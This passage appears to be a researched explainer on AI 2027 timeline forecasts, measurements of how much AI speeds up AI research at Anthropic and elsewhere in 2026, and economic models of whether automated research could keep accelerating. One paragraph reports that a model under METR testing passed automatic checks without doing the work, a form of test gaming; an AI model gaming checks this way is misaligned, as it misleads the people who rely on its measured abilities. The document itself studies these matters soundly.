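Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes found. He agreed that a widely shared graph of the accelerating curve did not match the model's output, and that the RE-Bench stage might not belong in the model. But he stood by the main result, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and still considered the forecast the best available. He first ruled out a significant change to the authors' overall median, but later edited his reply to allow for one.

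Lifland defended the accelerating curve by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because it involves few new skills. If time horizons instead grew only exponentially, he thought the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would drop well below the 25% to 40% that his updated models gave, but would still exceed 10%. He conceded that the choice of this particular curve was fairly arbitrary.

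He had already begun changing the model before the critique appeared. An update in May 2025 moved the horizon method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the preferred method's median from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic list how many months each change moved the median, but these figures are accurate only to a month or two, so they don't add up exactly to the totals.

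| Change in May 2025 | Horizon method | Preferred method |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as software improves | +13 | +8 |
| Acceleration of the horizon trend may start later | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of staff growth | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of compute growth | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |

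In both methods, the largest change came from the feedback-loop assumption about how much extra progress extra research brings. Changing the odds on the shape of the curve moved the horizon method by five months and barely moved the authors' preferred one, which supports their defence that the preferred method depends less on the curve. The results also support titotal's complaint that the effect of AI's help rested on an equation with little justification, since the authors later changed that part most.

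*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely each calculation and graph should match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. This is reasonable for details such as the first points of the trend. It is less convincing for the multipliers before the superhuman coder, because the mismatch with 2022 pointed to a real error in the code.

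### Sensitivity in the later models

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model removed the faulty treatment of AI help, but its dates still depend heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. A single parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and it produces the swing from 2028 to 2049 that Kwa objected to.

Kokotajlo tested a less extreme change, in which doublings never get easier and his other settings stay the same. This moved the arrival of the Automated Coder to 2034, five years later than with his preferred setting. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, it arrived in 2030. So most of the delay disappears if the recent pace continues. He doubted that it would, because part of the speed came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, one kind of training, and they would run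 out of room to do so once it took up most of their training compute.

The time horizon an Automated Coder would need is a separate uncertainty. Kokotajlo wondered whether it would be one month or 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, or about ten more doublings. Those doublings would take nearly three and a half years at four months each, or six years at METR's older estimate of seven months. Measuring present horizons more accurately would not reduce this uncertainty, because it is about which horizon would indicate an Automated Coder.

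Kwa tested the sensitivity of his eight-parameter model for METR by varying each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random. One of the two that moved the date of 99% automation the most was β, which sets how quickly research gets harder. Once software is 100 times more efficient, the same research effort improves it at a quarter of the original percentage rate if β is 0.3, the low end of his range, and at a hundredth if β is 1, the high end. Even so, a β of 0.9 delays the median date only to 2034.

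The other assumption is how much more capable AI must become to take over a larger share of the work. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year with no feedback loop, and the automated share began at the middle of Kwa's range, his lowest value for this input would bring 99% automation around the start of 2029. His highest would bring it in spring 2034, more than five years later. In his test, slow automation alone puts the median in 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. He concludes that dates later than 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β.

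Labour's share in research output hardly affects the dates. Kwa attributes this to the rapid growth of both labour and compute. In his starting values, the research staff doubles every year and automation multiplies its output by about 1.4, so effective labour grows about 2.8-fold a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold. Because the two rates are so close, it makes little difference which input counts for more.

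This result limits what the bottleneck argument implies about dates. Erdil and Barnett questioned whether abundant AI labour could make up for scarce experiment compute, but in Kwa's model neither labour nor compute grows far ahead of the other before AI does nearly all of the research. Their objection applies fully only if labour then multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed, as in AI 2027's takeoff forecast.

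## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Changing AI 2027's speedup multipliers for AI that still works alongside people can move the scenario's dates by years. These are also its only multipliers that anyone can yet compare with what has happened. The measurements seem to contradict one another, with published figures for 2026 ranging from less than 2 to 52 for Anthropic alone.

| Measurement at Anthropic | Increase |
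|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times |
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it, April 2026 | 52 times |
| Output research staff thought they gained from AI, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Productivity staff reported with the newest internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9 times |

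The figures for code, the training program and the March poll come from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The other two figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted the AI 2027 team's November forecasts.

The figures differ mainly because they measure different stages of AI research. Programmers write code to finish tasks, tasks add up to projects, and a few projects improve the next model. A speedup at one stage carries over in full only if everything else in the next stage speeds up just as much, which rarely happens.

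### Lines of code

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Only Anthropic has the records behind these numbers, but the numbers fit what other developers describe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google as saying it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and OpenAI as saying it uses AI in practically every part of the company.

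Claude's share of the code can rise without speeding up the work. If Claude writes a function and the engineer spends the saved time checking it, the work takes as long as before. The amount of code is more informative, and the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls even this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

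The two figures are also hard to reconcile if taken literally. If people still write 20% of eight times as much code, they write 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe when one employee reports not having written any code for about five months. The likely explanation, given in a footnote, is that Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work and that the code they don't credit to Claude includes files generated by other software. The company's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

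Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and Claude now checks every proposed change before it is merged. The company has also found that its staff come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Thomas Kwa, who built METR's eight-parameter model, nevertheless thinks the eightfold figure implies a large gain. If coding took half of a researcher's time and Amdahl's law applied strictly, even instant coding would only double the code the researcher merged. Staff merged eight times as much, so the other work can't limit them that strictly. Kwa (2026) concludes that if each line is as good as before, coding agents more than double researchers' output under every standard economic model. Others at METR disagree. One reader replied that the extra code lets teams test more product ideas, but good ideas turn up about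 as often as before.

The conclusion is sensitive to what share of the job coding used to be. In one simple model, people keep splitting their time between coding and other work in the same proportions. If coding's share of the job is s and the amount of code they produce grows by a factor of m, their output grows by a factor of m^s.

| Coding's share of the job | Output if code rose 8 times | Output if useful code rose 4 times |
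|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 30% | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

AI speeds up research less than it speeds up researchers, because research also needs experiments, which require chips. If compute stays fixed, the ranges in Kwa's own timelines model imply that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up software progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. So a company can have AI write nearly all of its code, merge eight times as much code as before, and still improve its software less than 1.5 times as fast.

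### Finished tasks

Timing people as they work avoids the problem of counting code. METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers who worked on major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time, an average overestimate of 40 percentage points.

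METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Ten people from the original trial came back, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
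| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Saving 18% of the time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast, and saving 4% makes one 1.04 times as fast. Both late-2025 results are consistent with no time saved. The change in the original group is still large. In under a year, they went from taking 19% longer with AI than without it to taking 18% less time.

METR considers the new results unreliable and probably an underestimate of the speedup, because AI had become so useful that some developers avoided working without it. Some refused to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

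A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour jobs that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour job that AI cuts to two hours. The jobs take 38 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.9. If the developer never submits the long job, the trial will show no speed-up. Timing the work also became harder, because people who ran several AI agents often worked on something else while they waited.

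*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, puts the speed-up between 5% and 25%, depending on the task and the developer. An estimate using deliberately high values came to about 20%. The missing tasks would therefore have to differ greatly from the recorded ones for the true speed-up in late 2025 to be close to twofold.

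Counts of finished work give higher estimates of AI's speedup than timed trials do. In a study of 802 developers, He et al. (2026) estimated a 2.09-fold increase in pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a shared project). Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce by hand each change to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work on a small but growing share of days.

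These counts share a weakness, because time saved on a task is not the same as value gained. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work. But nobody at the company would have spent four years on it, so the gain was the value of the fixes rather than four years of labor.

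METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought that AI made their work about three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One of those three questions also asked about other years, and the typical answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027.

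METR (2026) gives reasons to think that even the value figures are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their own productivity in the 2025 trial, reported lower gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

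The survey's figure of 1.3 for March 2025 can be roughly checked against METR's trial, which timed developers at that time and found them slower with AI. The survey reached a different and broader group, so 1.3 may still be right for them. But if people overstated their gains in 2026 by as much as this comparison suggests they did for 2025, the reported figure of 2 would shrink to about 1.3.

Anthropic's polls have the same problem, only worse. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, users of the newest internal model put their gain at around 12 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier with Claude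 Mythos 5. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The rise between polls is probably more informative than any single result.

The 52-fold result comes from a single task. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The company warns that the result does not show how much AI could speed up real training runs, because it depends on how much waste the starting code contains. The result is good evidence that AI is now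 better than people at improving code towards a fixed score.

### Finished projects

A project also includes work between tasks, such as deciding what to build, fitting the parts together and throwing away what fails. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. The ratio may be different in AI research, because AI companies write much of their code for experiments they never release, but research output probably also rises less than coding activity.

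Agents can already complete some research projects almost alone. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

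Without a scoring rule, the agents did much worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. They match the pattern at Anthropic, where Claude carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people but lags far behind them in choosing goals.

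Anthropic has tried to measure that last skill. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion won 51% of the time, and five months later Mythos Preview's won 64% of the time. The rise shows that newer models give better advice when a researcher has taken a wrong turn. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

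The broadest measure of automation at Anthropic is the company's estimate of the share of its R&D work that Claude "leads", meaning completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no outsider has reproduced the figure. If the 26% represents human effort that the company no longer needs, its staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. This excludes the gains from AI assisting with the rest of the work, which seem to be larger. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

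OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI used its own measurements to show which tasks the system can do, but did not give a multiplier for research speed. Naam saw a flat line in OpenAI's data on real research tasks, where a strong feedback loop should have produced acceleration. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

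### Time horizons

Time horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours and could not be more precise because it had no longer tasks to test the model on. But horizons don't measure automation directly, so these figures don't mean that AI now does a working day of research at a time.

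Time horizons measure something narrower than the ability to do a researcher's job. A model's horizon is usually the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a company that handed over every task of that length would get back as many failures as successes. The test tasks also have clear instructions and clear criteria for success, while researchers have to deal with vague instructions and other people's half-finished work. In practice, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

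The newest models have also made time horizons harder to measure reliably. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A model that passes the automatic check without doing the work can get a long time horizon if METR counts those runs as successes, and a much shorter one if it counts them as failures. Time horizons are good evidence that AI can attempt more of AI research each year, but they don't measure how much AI speeds up that research.

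### The pace of progress

The most direct way to estimate a speed-up is to measure how fast a company's models are improving. Anthropic had told investors and the public for months that its pace was rising but had not doubled. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. In September, it published a system card (the technical document released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, in which it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and found no sustained doubling. In the card for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated about 1.7 times.

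METR's figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) also comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because METR added models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump from Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's earlier analysis had placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months, while the later but less capable Claude Opus 4.7 fell roughly on the old line. Including the unreleased models turns that one high point into a steeper trend, but outsiders can't test those models, so they can't check this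 part of the evidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. METR therefore credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and a smaller share in late 2025, when other causes probably played a large role. The 80% is METR's judgment, based largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check.

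Growth between 2023 and 2025 may be a poor basis for comparison. METR warned that it may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An earlier Epoch AI finding is a reason to take that possibility seriously. On three measures of ability, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

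METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, begins before reasoning models arrived. Some of the doubling could come from a change in how companies train models rather than from AI's help with research. That change probably doesn't explain all of the doubling, since the steeper line begins about a year after the first reasoning models. Still, an index can speed up for reasons unrelated to a feedback loop.

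Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a pace twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in early November that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that the company already meets it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

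METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had taken the opposite view in its August report. METR had also criticised the company's previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion on automated research.

The numbers don't settle the dispute, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2 but also values well below it, and because METR compared the present pace with a 19-month average, which may be lower than the fastest sustained rate that the policy refers to. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. The views of people who expected little speed-up have changed most. Mowshowitz recalls that the safety researcher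 Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

METR's estimate also leaves it unclear how much labour matters. Lifland and colleagues put AI's part of the acceleration at a factor of about 1.7. Under the ranges in Kwa's model, labour alone could produce that only if researchers got at least four and a half times as much done. That is far above anything in the trials, but close to what Anthropic's staff claimed in March. Either the polls were more accurate than they seemed, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI helps in ways that no measure of labour captures, such as better experiments. In a note for METR, two of the researchers behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* call the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their analysis,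 and argue that AI companies could release much more data on it.

### AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 forecast a software multiplier of about 1.1 in 2025 and 1.5 in early 2026. The 2025 value seems reasonable, since METR's first trial found no gain on individual tasks and AI's other contributions were small. The early 2026 value was probably too high, because the late-2025 trial implies speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 on tasks, and the speed-up in research progress would be smaller. Even if Anthropic's staff were producing four times as much in March, Kwa's ranges would imply a software multiplier of 1.1 to 1.6.

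The comparison looks different by October. METR estimated the pace of overall AI progress, while AI 2027's multipliers cover only software, so METR's range has to be converted before the two can be compared. The conversion in the table attributes 80% of the acceleration, on a logarithmic scale, to AI, as Lifland and colleagues did, and half of normal progress to software, as AI 2027 does.

| Anthropic's pace against its old rate | AI's part of the speed-up | Software multiplier | Nearest point in AI 2027 |
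|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end) | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 (central estimate) | 1.7 | 2.5 | January 2027 |
| 3 (high end) | 2.4 | 3.8 | March 2027 |

Anthropic was a few months ahead of AI 2027 on the central estimate and most of a year behind on the low one. The high estimate is close to the multiplier of a superhuman coder, which nobody claims to have built, so either that estimate is too high or AI can speed up research that much without taking over all the coding. AI 2027's multipliers describe the leading company, but the same comparison isn't possible for OpenAI or Google because only Anthropic has opened its data to an investigation of this depth.

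The AI 2027 team has also graded the scenario on a wider set of predictions. They judged that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario places the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of that pace, it would arrive around March 2028, and at a constant 75%, around November 2027. The team was grading its own work, but the result is unflattering enough that bias is a smaller problem than averaging very different things into one percentage. By late 2026 the scenario had been too fast on AI's abilities overall but, if METR is right, slightly too slow on how much AI speeds up research at the company METR examined.

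## Whether the loop can sustain itself

METR's estimate is for a company where people still direct the research. Takeoff scenarios depend on what happens once AI does all of it, and they tend to treat two questions as one. The first is how much faster research would go when AI took over the last task. The second is whether research would then keep accelerating, with each software improvement bringing the next one sooner. The answers can differ, since a large initial speed-up can fade and a self-sustaining loop can start slowly.

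Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. They then ask, as a separate question, whether progress would keep accelerating.

Chan and colleagues estimate that workforce at the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. They divide that by 500,000, roughly the number of tokens models used on runs of up to eight hours in a test of AI research skills. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that none of OpenAI's computing power goes to serving customers.

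A workforce thousands of times larger would speed up research by a much smaller factor, and by no more than five times if the manufacturing elasticity applies. The initial speed-up is therefore very uncertain, even if the workforce estimate is right.

### The condition for acceleration

The second question depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation. Leaving out a constant, it says that

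growth rate of software quality = E^λ ÷ A^β

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. As in Kwa's model, β sets how quickly research gets harder.

While humans do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles whenever A doubles. Each doubling of A then multiplies its growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because of the shortage of ideas. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ ÷ β is above 1.

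Researchers can estimate *r* from the period before full automation. If software improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers kept growing, the added researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of further progress. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubled 1.2 times for every doubling of the workforce, *r* would be 1.2.

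### A burst that fades

Even with an *r* below 1, full automation could produce a lot of progress. The table applies the equation to a company with a fixed stock of chips and a β of 1. It uses Chan and colleagues' figure for recent progress, a doubling of software efficiency every 4.5 months. Each entry gives the software progress in the first year after full automation, in years of progress at the old rate.

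| *r* | Research starts 3 times faster | Research starts 10 times faster | Research starts 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.7 | 1.8 years | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |

If *r* is 0.7 and automation initially makes software progress ten times faster, the company would make about three and a half years of progress at the pre-automation pace in the first year, more than it would with a constant threefold speed-up. The second year would add only about 1.1 years, and by its end software would be improving more slowly than before automation, when staff and chips were still growing.

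These figures count only software progress. If chips kept improving at their usual rate and supplied half of normal progress, 3.4 years of software progress in one year would amount to about 2.2 years of overall progress. That would be very fast, but far slower than the pace in the last few months of AI 2027.

### Estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) collects most of the published estimates of *r*. They include 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, and estimates from *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which models the initial speed-up, the acceleration and the distance to the limits of software. The lowest estimate comes from a 2024 paper on computer chess by Ege Erdil and two colleagues.

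| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | third subfield | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

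Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it. The table's six rows are not fully independent, because the estimates by Eth and Davidson and by Davidson and Houlden both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. AI 2027's implied value of about 4 is at the top of Eth and Davidson's range.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's numbers to calculate how the pace of software progress would change after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then make growth 2^0.39 = 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. The pace would be ten times today's after about 8.5 doublings, which would take about 17 months if the first doubling took 4.5 months.

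This calculation covers only the second question, because it starts from today's pace without any initial speed-up. If full automation immediately made research five times faster, the further tenfold acceleration would take three to four months.

The result is very sensitive to *r*. With the same β, research would reach the tenfold pace in about 9 months if *r* were 1.9, and in about 31 months if *r* were 1.2. At an *r* of 1.2, software would have to become almost 90,000 times as efficient to reach that pace. That is far beyond the median gain in Davidson's 2023 report, and even a thousandfold gain would only quadruple the pace. An *r* modestly above 1 could therefore satisfy the condition for an explosion without producing a speedup that people would call an explosion.

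The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1 because colleagues usually get in each other's way. Something else was probably growing alongside the workforce, and its effect was attributed to the researchers. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

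### What the historical data mix together

Compute is the obvious candidate for that missing factor, since every estimate of *r* for AI comes from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates could therefore be too high for a period when the stock of chips is fixed.

The effect could be large. Tadepalli cites Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scales produced a 2,700-fold gain, which leaves only about 2.6-fold from those that work equally well at any scale.

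Cunningham and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. In that case, AI would soon stop improving if compute stopped growing, whatever ideas the automated researchers had. But they also suggest that human researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their employers kept giving them more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms, and automated researchers could do the same.

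The estimates might also be too low. Most of them measure only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and leave out gains from later training and better tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant researcher, the equation understates the value of improvements in ability.

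Other problems could push the estimates either way. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses work in neighbouring fields. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. And economists have tested the equation mostly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

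### Whether labour can replace experiments

The equation for *r* also leaves out experiment compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers and experiment compute can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. If companies respond to cheaper compute by buying much more of it relative to labour, the two are good substitutes. If the proportions stay much the same, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

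The same data led to opposite conclusions, depending on how experiment compute was measured. One version measures it by the amount of compute, so a company with ten times as much can do ten times as much experimenting. In that version, compute and labour are substitutes, and a huge AI workforce could make up for a fixed stock of chips.

The other version assumes that a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training runs. If a company's experiment compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can do no more useful experiments than before. Under this assumption, labour and compute are close to perfect complements, so extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data would then rule out a software-only explosion. Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because they make experiments and full-scale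 training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

It isn't clear which version is closer to the truth. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a large AI workforce might find better ways to do so. This disagreement is more specific than the one over manufacturing elasticities. It depends on how small an experiment can be and still be informative, which AI companies could test.

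Companies spend most of their research compute on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. That shows how much companies value experiments, but not how much a fixed number of experiments would hold back research if AI labour grew.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, also objects that the usual equation lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his model divides AI progress into two parts.

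Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks, so it improves when AI does a task better or with less compute. The tasks are complements, so fast progress on some can't fully make up for slow progress on the rest.

If only efficiency improves, the automated tasks take very little compute, but research can go no faster than humans finish the others. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over all of them. Efficiency improvements enlarge the AI workforce, much as population growth enlarges a human one. The acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if both improve quickly, and the slower of the two limits the pace.

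Tadepalli measures each part with its own version of *r*, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, the calculation is the ratio already described:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 is the yearly growth in efficiency and the 0.86 is the yearly growth in research staff, both in logarithmic units. This means efficiency multiplies by 2.5 and staff by 2.4 each year.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and uses the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test to estimate how much work lies in longer tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Counting only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from software, he gets a capability ratio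 of 3.45.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Each of the 200,000 simulations draws the uncertain inputs at random. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker part, which holds in 80% of the simulations.

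The capability result holds under fairly harsh assumptions. Even if tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the ratio would be about 1.35 with the other inputs at their central values. It would fall below 1 if very long tasks also made up much more of research work than METR's test suggests. That may well be the case, because METR's tasks are much tidier than a researcher's work.

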